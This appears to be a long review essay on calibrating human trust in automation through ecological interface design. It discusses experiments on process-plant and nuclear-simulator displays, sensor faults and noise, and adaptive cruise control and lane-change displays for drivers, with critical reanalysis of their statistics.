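The average error for the two drivers falls from 22.5 points to 15, so an experimenter could report that the display improved calibration. But neither driver has become better at adjusting their trust between dry weather and rain, and Anna now overtrusts the aid by 30 points in the rain.

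Most of Lee and See's practical advice concerns what to show, and their case is stronger there. They want designers to show the automation's past performance and how it varied with the situation, reveal intermediate results, and explain what the automation is for. They also suggest simplifying its algorithms, and say that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can judge it more accurately. They acknowledge that researchers had done little work on how interface features influence feelings.

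### What a fair test needs

Wischnewski and colleagues concluded that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can conclude about a design's effects. A fair test of whether an ecological format itself makes trust more appropriate needs the same information in both displays, automation whose capability varies, separate measures of trust and reliance, and some failures that the display does not reveal.

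Two displays contain equal information if operators could work out from either one everything they could work out from the other. Vicente and Rasmussen's two interfaces for DURESS would not qualify, because operators could work out only some of the fuller display's variables from the simpler one. If people do better with the fuller display, the extra variables may be the reason. A researcher who wants to attribute the improvement to the format has to rule out that explanation, though a company choosing between two finished products may not care about the cause.

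Anna and Ben show why the automation's capability must vary. If the aid were equally accurate in all weather, researchers couldn't tell whether a display helped people notice a change in its accuracy. Researchers need to look at individuals as well as averages. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's hardly changed. General trustfulness poorly predicts who will do well. In one experiment with automation of constant reliability, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

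Trust needs to be measured separately from reliance because a display can change reliance without changing trust. A clearer display might give an operator more time to run the valve by hand, so that she uses the controller less but trusts it as much as before. Trust ratings, however, may reflect a good impression of the system as a whole rather than trust in it. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, describes a scorecard for AI systems that uses nine criteria for judging human intelligence analysis, including visualisation. Many of the criteria are only distantly related to trust, but the scores correlated surprisingly well with those from accepted trust questionnaires. Both may measure either trustworthiness or how much people like the system.

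The kind of automation affects what researchers can learn from these measures. A person can ignore an aid that highlights targets and still see whether it is right, but she cannot see how well an automatic pump controller works unless she uses it. Lee and See point out that a small difference in initial trust can therefore grow. An operator who starts with slightly more trust leaves the controller on, sees it work and trusts it more, while one who starts with slightly less takes over and learns nothing that would change her mind. If an attractive display led some participants to leave the controller on at the start, it could have a large effect on their later trust without adding any information. In a short experiment, researchers might mistake this first impression for a lasting change.

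Finally, the experiment must include some failures that the display does not show. Suppose the controller's symbol fades whenever the system detects foam, and the experimenters include only failures that the system detects. Participants then do best by believing the display completely, so the experimenters cannot tell blind faith from appropriate trust. In trials where the foam detector fails, the symbol stays bright while the tank runs low. Participants who check the water level should notice, but those who rely on the symbol may not. Any harm from a more persuasive format should appear in these trials.

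Such a test would show whether format matters, but not whether its effect comes through reasoning, analogy or feeling. To separate these, researchers would have to change one while holding the others as constant as they could. For instance, they might show everyone the same display but give half the participants a false account of the controller's reputation.

### Later accounts of trust

Some later researchers have explained reliance without three separate processes. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built a computer model of people deciding whether to consult and rely on an automated assistant. The task was a visual search in an interface for uncrewed aircraft. The model uses instance-based learning, in which a person judges a new case from memories of past encounters and their outcomes, with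 recent and similar ones counting most. It closely matched measures of people's reliance decisions.

Memory could also explain why failures change trust more than successes do, a pattern that looks emotional. Suppose an operator judges the controller by its average record, and it has worked nine times out of ten. One more success raises the average from 90% to about 91%, but a failure lowers it to about 82%. The failure has roughly nine times the effect, even if the operator has no feelings about it. Feeling could still be involved, because a model can predict what people do without reproducing how they do it, but a sharp drop in trust after a failure is weak evidence for a separate affective process.

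Chiou instead criticizes Lee and See's model of how trust works as narrow, though she considers their definition of trust robust. The model treats people as processing information under supervisory control, in which a person monitors a capable machine and steps in when necessary. In her view, it fits tasks that mainly involve spotting signals, where the aim is to match people's expectations to the automation's capabilities, but is inadequate for more autonomous and interactive systems.

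In 2021 Chiou and John Lee, the co-author of the 2004 paper, proposed a broader account in *Trusting Automation*. Chiou says it keeps the concern with information and adds the social effects of highly capable automation in less controlled settings. She hypothesizes that trust in these settings will depend more on how people's and machines' decisions affect each other, whether their values align, and how the situation changes.

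Lee and See had already noted in their 2004 paper that trust between people is often mutual, whereas an ordinary controller does not respond to what its operator thinks of it. They cited an experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants quickly lost trust in both when performance declined, but their beliefs about how others saw them affected only their decisions to delegate to the supposed person. This difference may be smaller for the machines in the 2021 account, which adapt to their users.

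Responsivity is a central idea of the new account. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee, colleagues at Arizona State University, define it as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations within specific goal environments. A responsive tank controller might detect that the operator had missed a sign of foam and alert her, or change how it shared the work with her.

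Chiou and Lee accept that people need the right information at the right time, but argue that information alone will not be enough for people and AI to work well together in the long run. They add that too much information can tire people and lead them to hand both work and responsibility to a machine. This is a fair concern about ecological interface design, which aims to show every relevant constraint. Ecological displays partly reduce this problem by combining variables into patterns, so that the operator can judge a balance from the tilt of one line instead of calculating it from several numbers.

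They also acknowledge a criticism of the broader view, that researchers must turn it into something they can measure. Their project team began with 15 issues known to arise when people work with machines and grouped them under five working criteria:

- *ability*: the machine has the resources for its task and gives timely notice when it lacks them
- *human-centred*: it anticipates the person's needs and notices signals that she has missed
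- *collaboration*: the division of work is clear
- *contextualisation*: it monitors its surroundings and changes in its own capabilities
- *prioritisation*: it puts shared goals ahead of one person's local goals when they conflict

The team then searched for published studies that supported or contradicted these criteria. They found 2,981 distinct titles and prioritized 315. Chiou and Lee report substantial support for each criterion, though more for some of the underlying issues than for others. They had not yet tested the resulting rating tool with participants. By September 2025, Jessica Lee, Chiou and colleagues were presenting work from the same project on a trust questionnaire for AI, in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*. They criticized earlier research for treating trust as running in one direction and studying it in a single context.

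Responsivity extends the 2004 proposal from what a display shows to how the automation behaves, but does not solve the problem of persuasive formats. A controller that anticipates what its operator wants could lead her to trust its gauge more than she should, just as a realistic picture can. The ability criterion would help by requiring the controller to warn her about its limits, but the controller can warn her only about failures it can detect.

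## Process plants: finding faults, and trusting faulty sensors

An automatic controller can warn its operator only about failures it can detect. Vicente and Rasmussen intended ecological displays to help operators deal with the failures it can't detect. Many experiments on ecological interface design have used process plants. In most of them, researchers measured how well people ran the plant or found faults, but did not measure trust. An operator who finds a fault sooner has better evidence about the plant and the automation controlling it, but her trust may not change to match.

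### Experiments on DURESS

In *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente (1991) found that nobody had yet compared a display based on the abstraction hierarchy with any other kind. He did so for his doctorate, using DURESS, the simulated plant that heats and stores water. One display showed only physical variables. The other also showed functional variables, such as the water and heat balances. Some participants had theoretical training in how heat and fluids behave, and the rest were novices. They watched the plant run, diagnosed what had happened and then tried to recall the plant's state.

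The recall test comes from research on expertise. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, because they remember familiar patterns rather than individual pieces. Vicente applied the same idea by showing participants normal operation, faults and random behaviour. People who understand the plant's physics should recall its state better when the variables obey physical laws than when they change at random.

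Vicente concluded that the fuller display could better support reasoning because it more closely matched how a theoretical expert thinks about the plant. This suggests that an operator who doesn't know that the flows must balance may see a leaning line without recognising it as a sign of a fault.

Vicente's participants watched the plant for a short time, whereas real operators control one for years. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente therefore ran a six-month study, reported in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, using a later version of the simulation called DURESS II. They compared an ecological display with a more traditional piping-and-instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's pipes and equipment. Participants started up, tuned and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and unusual faults.

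A six-month study can show whether people learn from a display as well as perform better with it. Borst, Visser and colleagues write that studies of this length in process control found that students gained skill and knowledge from ecological displays, but also reported several limitations. If operators gain this knowledge too, they may be better able to judge an automatic controller even without the display.

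Individual differences can easily distort comparisons between small groups, so researchers in two DURESS experiments balanced the groups by cognitive style, which is how a person habitually takes in and organises information. While learning, participants with the ecological display reached their targets faster and controlled the plant more steadily.

The participants in these studies ran the plant themselves, so the results are about how well people understand and control a plant. They provide little evidence about whether people would trust an automatic controller appropriately.

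### Showing what the controller is trying to do

Furukawa and Inagaki, whose work Lee and See had cited, used a simulation of a partly automated plant to compare a standard ecological display with one that also showed the automation's intentions. The second display showed operators the automatic controllers' current goals, the means they were using, and how these contributed to the plant's main goal.

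The abstraction hierarchy suits this purpose because it already links means to ends. Suppose a controller normally uses one pump to supply reservoir A and a second to supply reservoir B. When the first pump weakens, the controller opens a valve to send some of the second pump's water to A. On a standard ecological display, the operator sees the second pump's flow divide, but she can't tell whether this is a fault or the controller's response to one. If the display also links the second pump to the goal of keeping A full, she can see that the controller diverted the water for that purpose. She can also see that B will run short if its demand rises, and step in before the controller reaches a situation it can't handle.

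Operators performed significantly better when the display showed the automation's intentions. Both displays were ecological, so the comparison isolates the effect of information about the automation better than the DURESS studies could. The result supports Lee and See's view that operators need to know the controller's purpose and process as well as the state of the plant.

But the reported gain was in performance, and there is more than one possible reason for it. Operators may have trusted the controller less near its limits, or they may simply have spent less time working out what it was doing. *Supporting System-Centered View of Operators Through Ecological Interface Design* (2003) reports two further experiments, one in flight simulation, and states that there is limited evidence that ecological displays improve people's work with automation.

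### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Students running a simulated water tank may behave differently from professionals running a power station. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays on a full-scale boiling-water reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. Six crews took part, all licensed to operate the plant that the simulator copies. The ecological displays covered only the plant's secondary side, which includes the turbine and the condenser, so the results concern the turbine operator in each crew.

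The researchers compared traditional, advanced and ecological displays, all with the same alarms. The traditional displays were computer versions of the control room's original wall panels. The advanced displays kept the same plant diagrams but added some graphics and small trend charts that process experts had chosen.

Each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the disturbances in only three of them. The researchers divided each scenario into a detection phase, the five to ten minutes before the first alarm, and a mitigation phase, the 30 to 40 minutes after it. Process experts had written ideal solutions in advance, and one of them watched the operators and scored them from 0 to 3 on each item.

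The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in the detection phase of scenarios that procedures did not cover. In the other three combinations of phase and scenario type, the three kinds of display differed little. The three-way interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in performance.

Vicente and Rasmussen's theory predicts this advantage. It also predicts a benefit while operators are dealing with an unanticipated event, but Lau and colleagues did not find one. Perhaps the alarm alerted every operator, so the ecological display no longer helped its users notice the problem sooner.

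The advanced displays also contained graphics but did not share the ecological displays' advantage in detection. Adding graphics to a conventional diagram was apparently not enough to produce that advantage. But the ecological displays differed in both content and form, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

The main result rests on only six scores per display, because each crew met each combination of display and scenario type once. The researchers also adjusted performance scores for workload, which operators rated on five items, one of which covered ambiguous displays and missing information. The adjustment therefore removed some of the difference between displays that the experiment was meant to measure. However, the ecological displays may have been at a disadvantage, because the crews had about seven hours of training for the study but years of experience with their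 own plant's panels.

The same research programme examined situation awareness, which is how well operators know what the plant is doing and can anticipate what it will do next. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found that ecological displays improved it in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, where operators could not rely on procedures, but found no such effect in scenarios with procedures. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, found that six crews new to ecological displays had about the same situation awareness overall as operators with traditional ones, and expected the crews to improve with training. The two findings are compatible if averaging over all the scenarios hides a benefit that occurs in only a few.

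One of Kwok's three measures was bias in operators' ratings of themselves. This resembles trust calibration, but the operators were judging their own ability rather than the automation's. The Halden results cover performance, workload and situation awareness, but not whether operators trusted the plant's automation appropriately.

These studies often have small samples because few people are licensed to run any one plant. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, Anokhin and Ivkin also had six licensed operators, who tried an ecological display on the full-scale simulator of the Leningrad nuclear plant. The operators had four months to get used to the display, compared with three days at Halden.

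### Making the plant's automation transparent

The Halden displays in that experiment showed the plant's constraints. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that showed what the automation was doing. They ran three experiments with licensed crews on a full-scale nuclear simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual components, including controllers, automatic protections and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock might prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. If the display hides the interlock, the operator presses "start" and nothing happens. A transparent display shows that the interlock is active and which condition triggered it. Operators performed better when the automation was transparent.

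In the third experiment, an automatic system carried out whole operating procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts more like an independent agent.

One possible reason is that component automation is easier to explain. A designer can show an interlock's condition beside the pump it blocks, and the operator can check it at a glance. To judge a system that carries out procedures, the operator has to know which step it has reached, why it chose that step, and whether the whole sequence still suits the plant's condition. But the third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and how the displays presented it, so a better display might have helped. The result does not rule out making procedure automation transparent.

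Designers expect transparency to make trust more appropriate, among other benefits, but Skraaning and Jamieson emphasise its results for human performance. In a later report with Jeffrey Joe, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), they warn against treating transparency and trust as the same. They argue that trust has many sources besides the information a system discloses, and that transparency has effects other than improving calibration. For example, an operator who can see why a pump will not start saves time whether or not her trust in the interlock changes.

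They also point out that engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. It can mean that people can see into the automation, or that they can see through it and forget it is there. The second is sometimes better. Electronic stability control corrects a skidding car without giving the driver an explanation, and it saves thousands of lives a year. In a 2009 experiment in the Halden laboratory, automation of the first kind overloaded operators. A display that shows everything can therefore leave operators with less time to check whether the automation is right.

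Skraaning and colleagues suggest a compromise for future automation whose workings are too complex to show in full, including AI-based systems. Operators would get a simplified rationale that lets them justify the system's decisions and build trust in them. This would improve resolution only if the rationale became less convincing whenever the system became less reliable.

### How a bad sensor distorts the picture

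Lee and See define automation to include technology that transforms information. An ecological display does this when it calculates balances from sensor readings, so operators need to trust it appropriately too. Reising's and St-Cyr's experiments on plant displays address a common objection to ecological interface design, that a display built from measurements is only as good as its sensors.

A display of a water balance needs the inflow, the outflow and the change in volume. If the plant has no outflow meter, a designer can calculate the outflow from the other two:

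outflow = inflow − change in volume per second

The table shows what happens in an invented example. The water level is steady in all three cases.

| What is happening | Inflow meter | Outflow, calculated | Outflow, from its own meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units flow in and 8 flow out | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, but the inflow meter reads 2 too high | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 flow in, 8 flow out and 2 leak away | 10 | 10 | 8 |

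When the display calculates the outflow, the operator always sees a perfect balance, because the calculation assumes that the balance holds. In the second case, a bad sensor corrupts two values at once, and in the third, the leak appears as water delivered to customers.

With a separate outflow meter, either the bad inflow meter or the leak would break the balance, and the operator could see that something was wrong. Redundant sensors therefore let operators use an ecological display to check the data it shows, but without them the display can make a false reading look normal.

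Automation that relies on one sensor can have the same problem. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which faulty sensors gave the wrong angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A flight-control system acted on this angle and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual and training, and the pilots had no way to infer from the cockpit what it was doing. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that the system might have been safe to leave in the background if it had acted only when several sensors agreed. A display comparing those sensors could also have shown the pilots that one of them was wrong.

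Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, tested the objection on a simulated pasteurisation plant, the kind Lee and Moray had used to study trust. He designed an ecological display and compared it with a conventional diagram of the plant. In steady conditions, sensor failures did not harm people's control of the plant with either display.

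Diagnosis depended more on where the data came from. The ecological display appeared to help when dedicated sensors supplied the values behind its graphics, but diagnoses became less accurate when it had to derive those values from sensors elsewhere in the plant. Even then, the display supported detection and general reasoning about faults better than the conventional diagram. Averaged over all conditions, neither display was better for diagnosis or control.

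In 2004, Reising and Penelope Sanderson reported a comparison of the two displays with full and minimal instrumentation. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and full instrumentation. With minimal instrumentation, their performance fell much further with the ecological display than with the conventional one. They then did slightly worse with the ecological display, but that difference was not statistically significant. A company that installs an ecological display without adding the sensors it needs may therefore gain nothing.

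The steeper fall has two plausible explanations. The ecological display may have lost more useful information when sensors were missing, or participants may have overtrusted a coherent picture and stopped looking for errors in the readings behind it. Diagnosis scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could do so by asking participants how much they trust each graphic under full and minimal instrumentation. If trust stayed the same while the graphics became less accurate, participants would be overtrusting the display.

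### Noisy measurements

Sensor noise is a milder problem than sensor failure, since noisy readings scatter around the true value, while a failed sensor can be consistently wrong. But noise can affect an ecological display more than a conventional one, because many ecological graphics show differences between measurements.

Suppose 10 units of water flow into a tank each second and 8 flow out. Each meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and the two errors are independent. The error in the difference between the flows then has a standard deviation of

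√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 units

The error in the difference between the two flows is about 0.7 units, or 35% of the true difference of 2 units, although each meter's error is only about 5 or 6% of its reading. The slope of a line joining the two flows will therefore waver much more, in proportion, than the readings. Averaging the last 25 readings would cut the error to about 0.14 units, but at one reading a second, the average would lag about 12 seconds behind the plant.

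St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, tested how well people cope with sensor noise on DURESS III, a later version of the simulation. They gradually increased the noise in selected sensors and compared an ecological display with a non-ecological one. St-Cyr's earlier dissertation on the same question, *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design* (2006), used a comparison display with a separate indicator for each sensor.

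Participants with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. This is good evidence that ordinary measurement error doesn't make the graphics useless. It doesn't contradict the 2004 results, because watching a graphic for a while often lets people discount random scatter but can't correct a value that is consistently wrong.

Speed is also an ambiguous sign of appropriate trust. As noise increases, a careful operator should put less weight on any single movement of the line and sometimes wait before acting. An operator who reaches her target quickly may have learned to ignore the noise, or she may be reacting to every movement in a simulation where mistakes have minor consequences. To tell which, researchers would have to compare her trust in the display with the accuracy of its graphics at each level of noise.

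Reising used the abstraction hierarchy to work out which measurements a display needs, and designers could use the same analysis to show operators where each value comes from. Designers might draw directly measured flows in solid colour and calculated ones in outline. An operator could then trust the measured flows more, which would improve the functional specificity of her trust. She would still need a second, independent measurement to discover that a flow meter had failed.

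## Adaptive cruise control: showing drivers where the automation stops coping

A plant operator who suspects a sensor usually has only other sensors to check it against, whereas a driver can look at the road. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the car ahead, which it tracks by radar. It uses only part of the car's braking power, so the driver has to take over if the car ahead brakes hard. She may also have to take over in heavy rain, which can stop the radar from detecting that car. She can see the car ahead and the rain, but not how hard the system can brake or whether the radar is still tracking the car.

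Drivers often misjudge these limits. In a 1995 experiment by Nilsson, drivers approaching a queue of stopped vehicles failed to intervene because they believed the cruise control would cope. When the US road-safety agency NHTSA studied early adopters, only two participants knew that their own system did not detect stopped vehicles. Participants trusted the system more as they gained experience, but they did not seem to become more complacent.

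In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) used ecological interface design to show ACC's limits on a screen. They knew of no earlier research on how to convey these limits so that drivers would rely on the system appropriately. Their experiment is therefore an early test of Lee and See's suggestion, and Lee worked on both.

### Cruise control without a display

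The need for a display came out of an earlier study by the same group. In 2005, Seppelt, Lees and Lee, in *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, had 16 people make two 18-minute drives in a simulator, one with cruise control available and one without. Each drive included periods of heavy traffic, in which the car ahead braked harder than the cruise control could, and periods of rain, in which the radar kept failing. Conditions worsened for 90 seconds and then eased. The drivers had these numbers of collisions:

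| | Drive without cruise control | Cruise control available but off | Cruise control on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In traffic, drivers took about 3.2 seconds to brake with the system on and 2.1 seconds in the drive without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the system had already begun to slow the car, so they still had more time to spare when they braked. Seppelt and colleagues concluded that cruise control made driving in traffic safer on balance, even though it kept reaching its limit. They found no such benefit in rain, because the system does not brake for a car it can no longer detect. The counts are rough evidence, since drivers spent different amounts of time in each of the three states.

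Reliance also lagged behind capability. At the same level of capability, drivers used the system more while it was getting worse than while it was recovering. They switched it off readily in rain and were slow to switch it back on, whereas in traffic they kept using it until its performance had declined a good deal. This looks like poor temporal specificity, but the drivers did not rate their trust, and some may have seen no point in switching the system back on for a minute or two.

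### The shape on the screen

Seppelt and Lee's display was a single yellow shape, controlled by three quantities, on a seven-inch dashboard-mounted screen. Suppose a driver is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 37.5 metres behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | What it changes | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | gap ÷ own speed | Position: the shape sinks as headway shrinks | 37.5 ÷ 25 = 1.5 s |
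| Inverse time to collision | relative speed ÷ gap | Height | 5 ÷ 37.5 = 0.13 per second |
| Relative speed | own speed − speed of car ahead | Width | 25 − 20 = 5 m/s |

Time headway is how long the driver would take to reach the point where the car ahead is now. Time to collision is how long she would take to hit it if neither car changed speed, here 7.5 seconds. The display uses the inverse of time to collision, so the shape grows taller as a collision gets closer.

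If the car ahead then slows to 10 metres per second, headway is still 1.5 seconds until the gap shrinks, so the shape initially stays where it is. But the relative speed has tripled to 15 metres per second and time to collision has fallen to 2.5 seconds, so the shape becomes three times as wide and as tall. It grows much as an approaching object does in the driver's view. A driver who watched only her headway would miss the change at first.

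While the driver is closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape is a triangle that points down like a yield (give way) sign. When the car ahead pulls away, the shape becomes a trapezoid, which Seppelt and Lee intended to look unthreatening. The driver can therefore use the shape as a cue to be ready or relax, and its size for more detail.

Dashed lines mark the limits of the automation. One near the bottom of the screen marks a headway of 1.5 seconds, the gap the cruise control tries to keep. Two slanted lines mark its braking limit of 0.28 g (about 2.7 m/s²), a third of the car's full braking power. When the triangle grows past the slanted lines, the system is braking as hard as it can.

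A little physics shows why the size of a triangle suits this purpose. If the car ahead holds its speed, the least steady braking that avoids a collision is

braking needed = (relative speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

In the first case, the braking needed is 25 ÷ 75, or 0.33 metres per second squared (0.03 g), which the cruise control can easily supply. After the car ahead slows to 10 metres per second, it is 225 ÷ 75, or 3 metres per second squared (0.31 g), which is beyond the limit. The formula also equals half the relative speed multiplied by the inverse time to collision. Those two quantities set the triangle's width and height, so its area is proportional to the braking needed. Seppelt and Lee do not describe the display in this way, and the relation fails for small triangles because the shape has a minimum size. But a large triangle still roughly shows the driver that hard braking is needed.

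Fixed lines can therefore mark the limit only approximately. A driver closing at 15 metres per second from 100 metres away sees a triangle as wide as the one in the dangerous case above, but needs only about 0.11 g of braking.

The display shows the radar's limits differently. As rain gets heavier, the yellow shape turns pale and then light grey. When the radar loses the car ahead, the shape freezes, then jumps to its new position when the signal returns. The cruise control and the display both depend on the radar, so they fail together. The same would happen in a plant where a controller and a graphic depend on one bad flow meter. While the car speeds up towards a vehicle the radar has lost, the frozen shape still shows the last safe gap.

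### What the drivers did

Seppelt and Lee randomly assigned 24 drivers to a group with the display or a group without it. Each driver made four 20-minute drives in a simulator, two in rain and two in traffic. In each condition, they drove once under manual control and once with cruise control available. They were told to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and to use cruise control only when conditions allowed safe driving at a steady speed. They could earn up to $5 for keeping close to that headway.

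In the traffic drives, the car ahead braked at 0.75 to 0.91 g, about three times as hard as the cruise control could, for half a second to a second. In the rain drives, the radar lost the car ahead for half a second to just over five seconds, and the cruise control accelerated towards 55 mph as if the road were clear. Each automated drive contained 44 possible failures, of which sixteen were barely perceptible, four were plainly threatening, and the rest were in between. A failure occurred only if the cruise control was on, so drivers who switched it off experienced fewer.

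The display helped most in traffic. Drivers without it reacted more slowly as the failures became more severe, while drivers with it braked after roughly the same delay each time. Drivers with the display also braked at a longer and less variable headway, around 1.5 seconds, and had no collisions, compared with five in the group without it.

In rain, the display had no statistically significant effect on how drivers responded to failures. Drivers mostly turned the cruise control off, so the two groups together braked in response to a radar failure only 46 times, which may have been too few to show a difference. Seppelt and Lee also suspected the display's design, because a radar failure is unrelated to what the car ahead is doing, and they thought the fading colour made it harder to notice that the shape had frozen.

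Another possible reason is that the colour faded as the rain got heavier, and drivers could already see and hear the rain. Visibility in the simulator fell from 1,000 metres to 10, which is a good enough reason to distrust any cruise control. A fading symbol is more useful when it shows something the person can't otherwise see, such as foam inside a tank. The freezing shape did show something new, that the radar had lost the car at that moment, but only to a driver who was looking at it and knew what it meant.

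Designers have worried that a continuous display would distract drivers, and some prefer to show nothing until the automation fails. To test for distraction, Seppelt and Lee had participants listen to descriptions of restaurants and answer questions about them as they drove. In the rain drives, participants with the display took an average of 2.9 seconds to answer and those without it took 4.1 seconds, with no significant difference in accuracy. In the traffic drives, the difference in response time was similar but narrowly missed significance. The display therefore seems to have made driving less demanding, or at least no more so.

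### Did drivers rely on cruise control more appropriately?

Seppelt and Lee conclude that in traffic they did. They base this on an analysis of the 163 times a driver switched from cruise control to manual control, using either the "Off" button or the brake pedal. A computer sorted these interventions into eight groups by the state of the two cars and how hard the driver braked. Four groups were early interventions, with an average time to collision of more than nine seconds. The other four, which Seppelt and Lee call unsafe, were late, with averages between 1.4 and 5.4 seconds.

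| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| "Proactive" interventions, mainly in traffic | 2 | 9 |
| All early interventions | 27 | 38 |
| Late interventions in the two traffic groups | 31 | 35 |
| All late interventions | 49 | 49 |

The claim rests mainly on the first row. Drivers with the display intervened before the worst braking nine times (once in rain), and those without it did so twice. But the display did not reduce late interventions. In the two traffic groups, there were 33 with the display and 31 without it, leaving out two that happened in rain.

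Even the increase is less certain than the reported *p*-value of 0.035 suggests. A chi-square test gives that figure when nine against two is compared with an even split. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.065. For the five collisions against none, the reported *p*-value is 0.025, and an exact test gives about 0.06. Both methods assume that the events are independent, but one driver could have had several collisions, and Seppelt and Lee do not report how many drivers collided. They also singled out one group of eight after finding no significant effect of the display on the pattern as a whole (*p* = 0.61).

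Some other evidence supports their view. In the two early groups typical of traffic, drivers without the display always used the brake, while those with it pressed the "Off" button in 10 of 16 cases. A driver who presses a button has probably decided to stop using the system, whereas one who brakes may have been forced to. The braking results are harder to interpret. The paper reports significantly more braking in response to traffic failures with the display, but its table of interventions, which covers both conditions, lists 51 takeovers by braking with the display and 52 without. The paper does not reconcile these figures.

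The simplest measure of reliance is the share of time drivers kept the cruise control on. When it was working normally, drivers had it on about two-thirds of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. Both groups used it less as failures became more severe and were slow to return to it afterwards, as in the 2005 study. Seppelt and Lee report no effect of the display on either tendency. If the display had improved temporal specificity, drivers who had it should have returned to the system sooner once it was working normally again.

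It is also unclear how much reliance would have been appropriate. Seppelt and Lee treat switching off early as a sign of good judgement. But in 2005 their group found that drivers in traffic were safer with the cruise control on, because its limited braking gave them more time. A driver who switches off before the car ahead brakes gives up that help. The best policy might be to leave the system on and be ready to brake, which would count as a late intervention. To judge between these policies, researchers would need to calculate the risk of each at every level of severity, as in the delegation experiments that compare people with a calculated ideal.

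Seppelt and Lee list measures of use, braking, headway and performance on the restaurant task, but no rating of trust. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats trust as distinct from actual use. Drivers who braked earlier might have trusted the cruise control less in heavy traffic, or trusted it just as much but noticed sooner that they were closing on the car ahead.

The manual drives favour the second account. Drivers with the display still kept a more consistent headway when they braked, even though there was no automation to trust or distrust. The experimenters had also pointed out the dashed lines and the two shapes, but explained only that the shape conveyed speed and distance. Both groups knew about the 0.28 g limit, but drivers would have had to work out what the lines represented before they could use them to see when the cruise control reached it. Much of the benefit could therefore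 have come from a better view of the gap, and little from seeing the automation's limits.

One group had the triangle display and the other had none, whereas a fair test would give both groups the same information in different displays. Seppelt and Lee reasoned that the icons in production cars would have added little because they showed only fixed settings, such as the chosen speed. That is a reasonable defence for a car maker, but plain numbers for headway and time to collision might have worked as well as the triangle. Neither group received collision warnings, so the experiment did not test the suggestion that informing drivers may be more effective than warning them. Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, went on to combine continuous visual and auditory displays.

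### Four displays for changing lanes

The same group did compare displays with each other, though for a different task, in two experiments from 2006 reported in *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems*. Lee, Hoffman and colleagues showed people a picture of a car's left wing mirror with a display superimposed on it. A vehicle was approaching from behind in the next lane. Participants judged whether changing lanes would be safe, safe only if they accelerated, or unsafe, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They did not drive, and no automation acted for them.

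Each participant used one of four displays. The conventional one was a horizontal bar whose length combined time headway and inverse time to collision. The other three were ecological, and one of these, Yield, used the same three quantities as the cruise-control display.

In the first experiment, 24 people watched each scene for two seconds. They were at least as fast and accurate with the bar as with any ecological display, and found it the least demanding. Yield caught up with the bar after the first few blocks of trials, but the other two ecological displays did not. In the second experiment, 32 people saw each scene for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Accuracy with the bar fell as viewing time got shorter. People were most accurate with Yield at every viewing time, and their accuracy with it hardly dropped when glances were short. With the other two ecological displays,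 accuracy fell when people had longer to look.

Lee and colleagues think people can work out from a bar how fast the other vehicle is approaching if they have time to watch the bar grow. Yield shows the relative speed directly, so a glance is enough. They note that a driver may have less than half a second to look in a real lane change.

Unlike the cruise-control experiment, these results provide evidence about display format. All three ecological displays were based on the distance between the vehicles and their relative speed, yet only one worked well. The displays did not show identical quantities, so this is not a pure test of format, but it is strong evidence that analysing the constraints does not guarantee a usable display. Lee and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend testing several designs cheaply before building one into a simulator.

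They also looked at whether people were more confident when they were right. The table gives the correlations between confidence and accuracy in the first experiment for the two best displays.

| Situation | Bar | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Safe with acceleration | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.40 |

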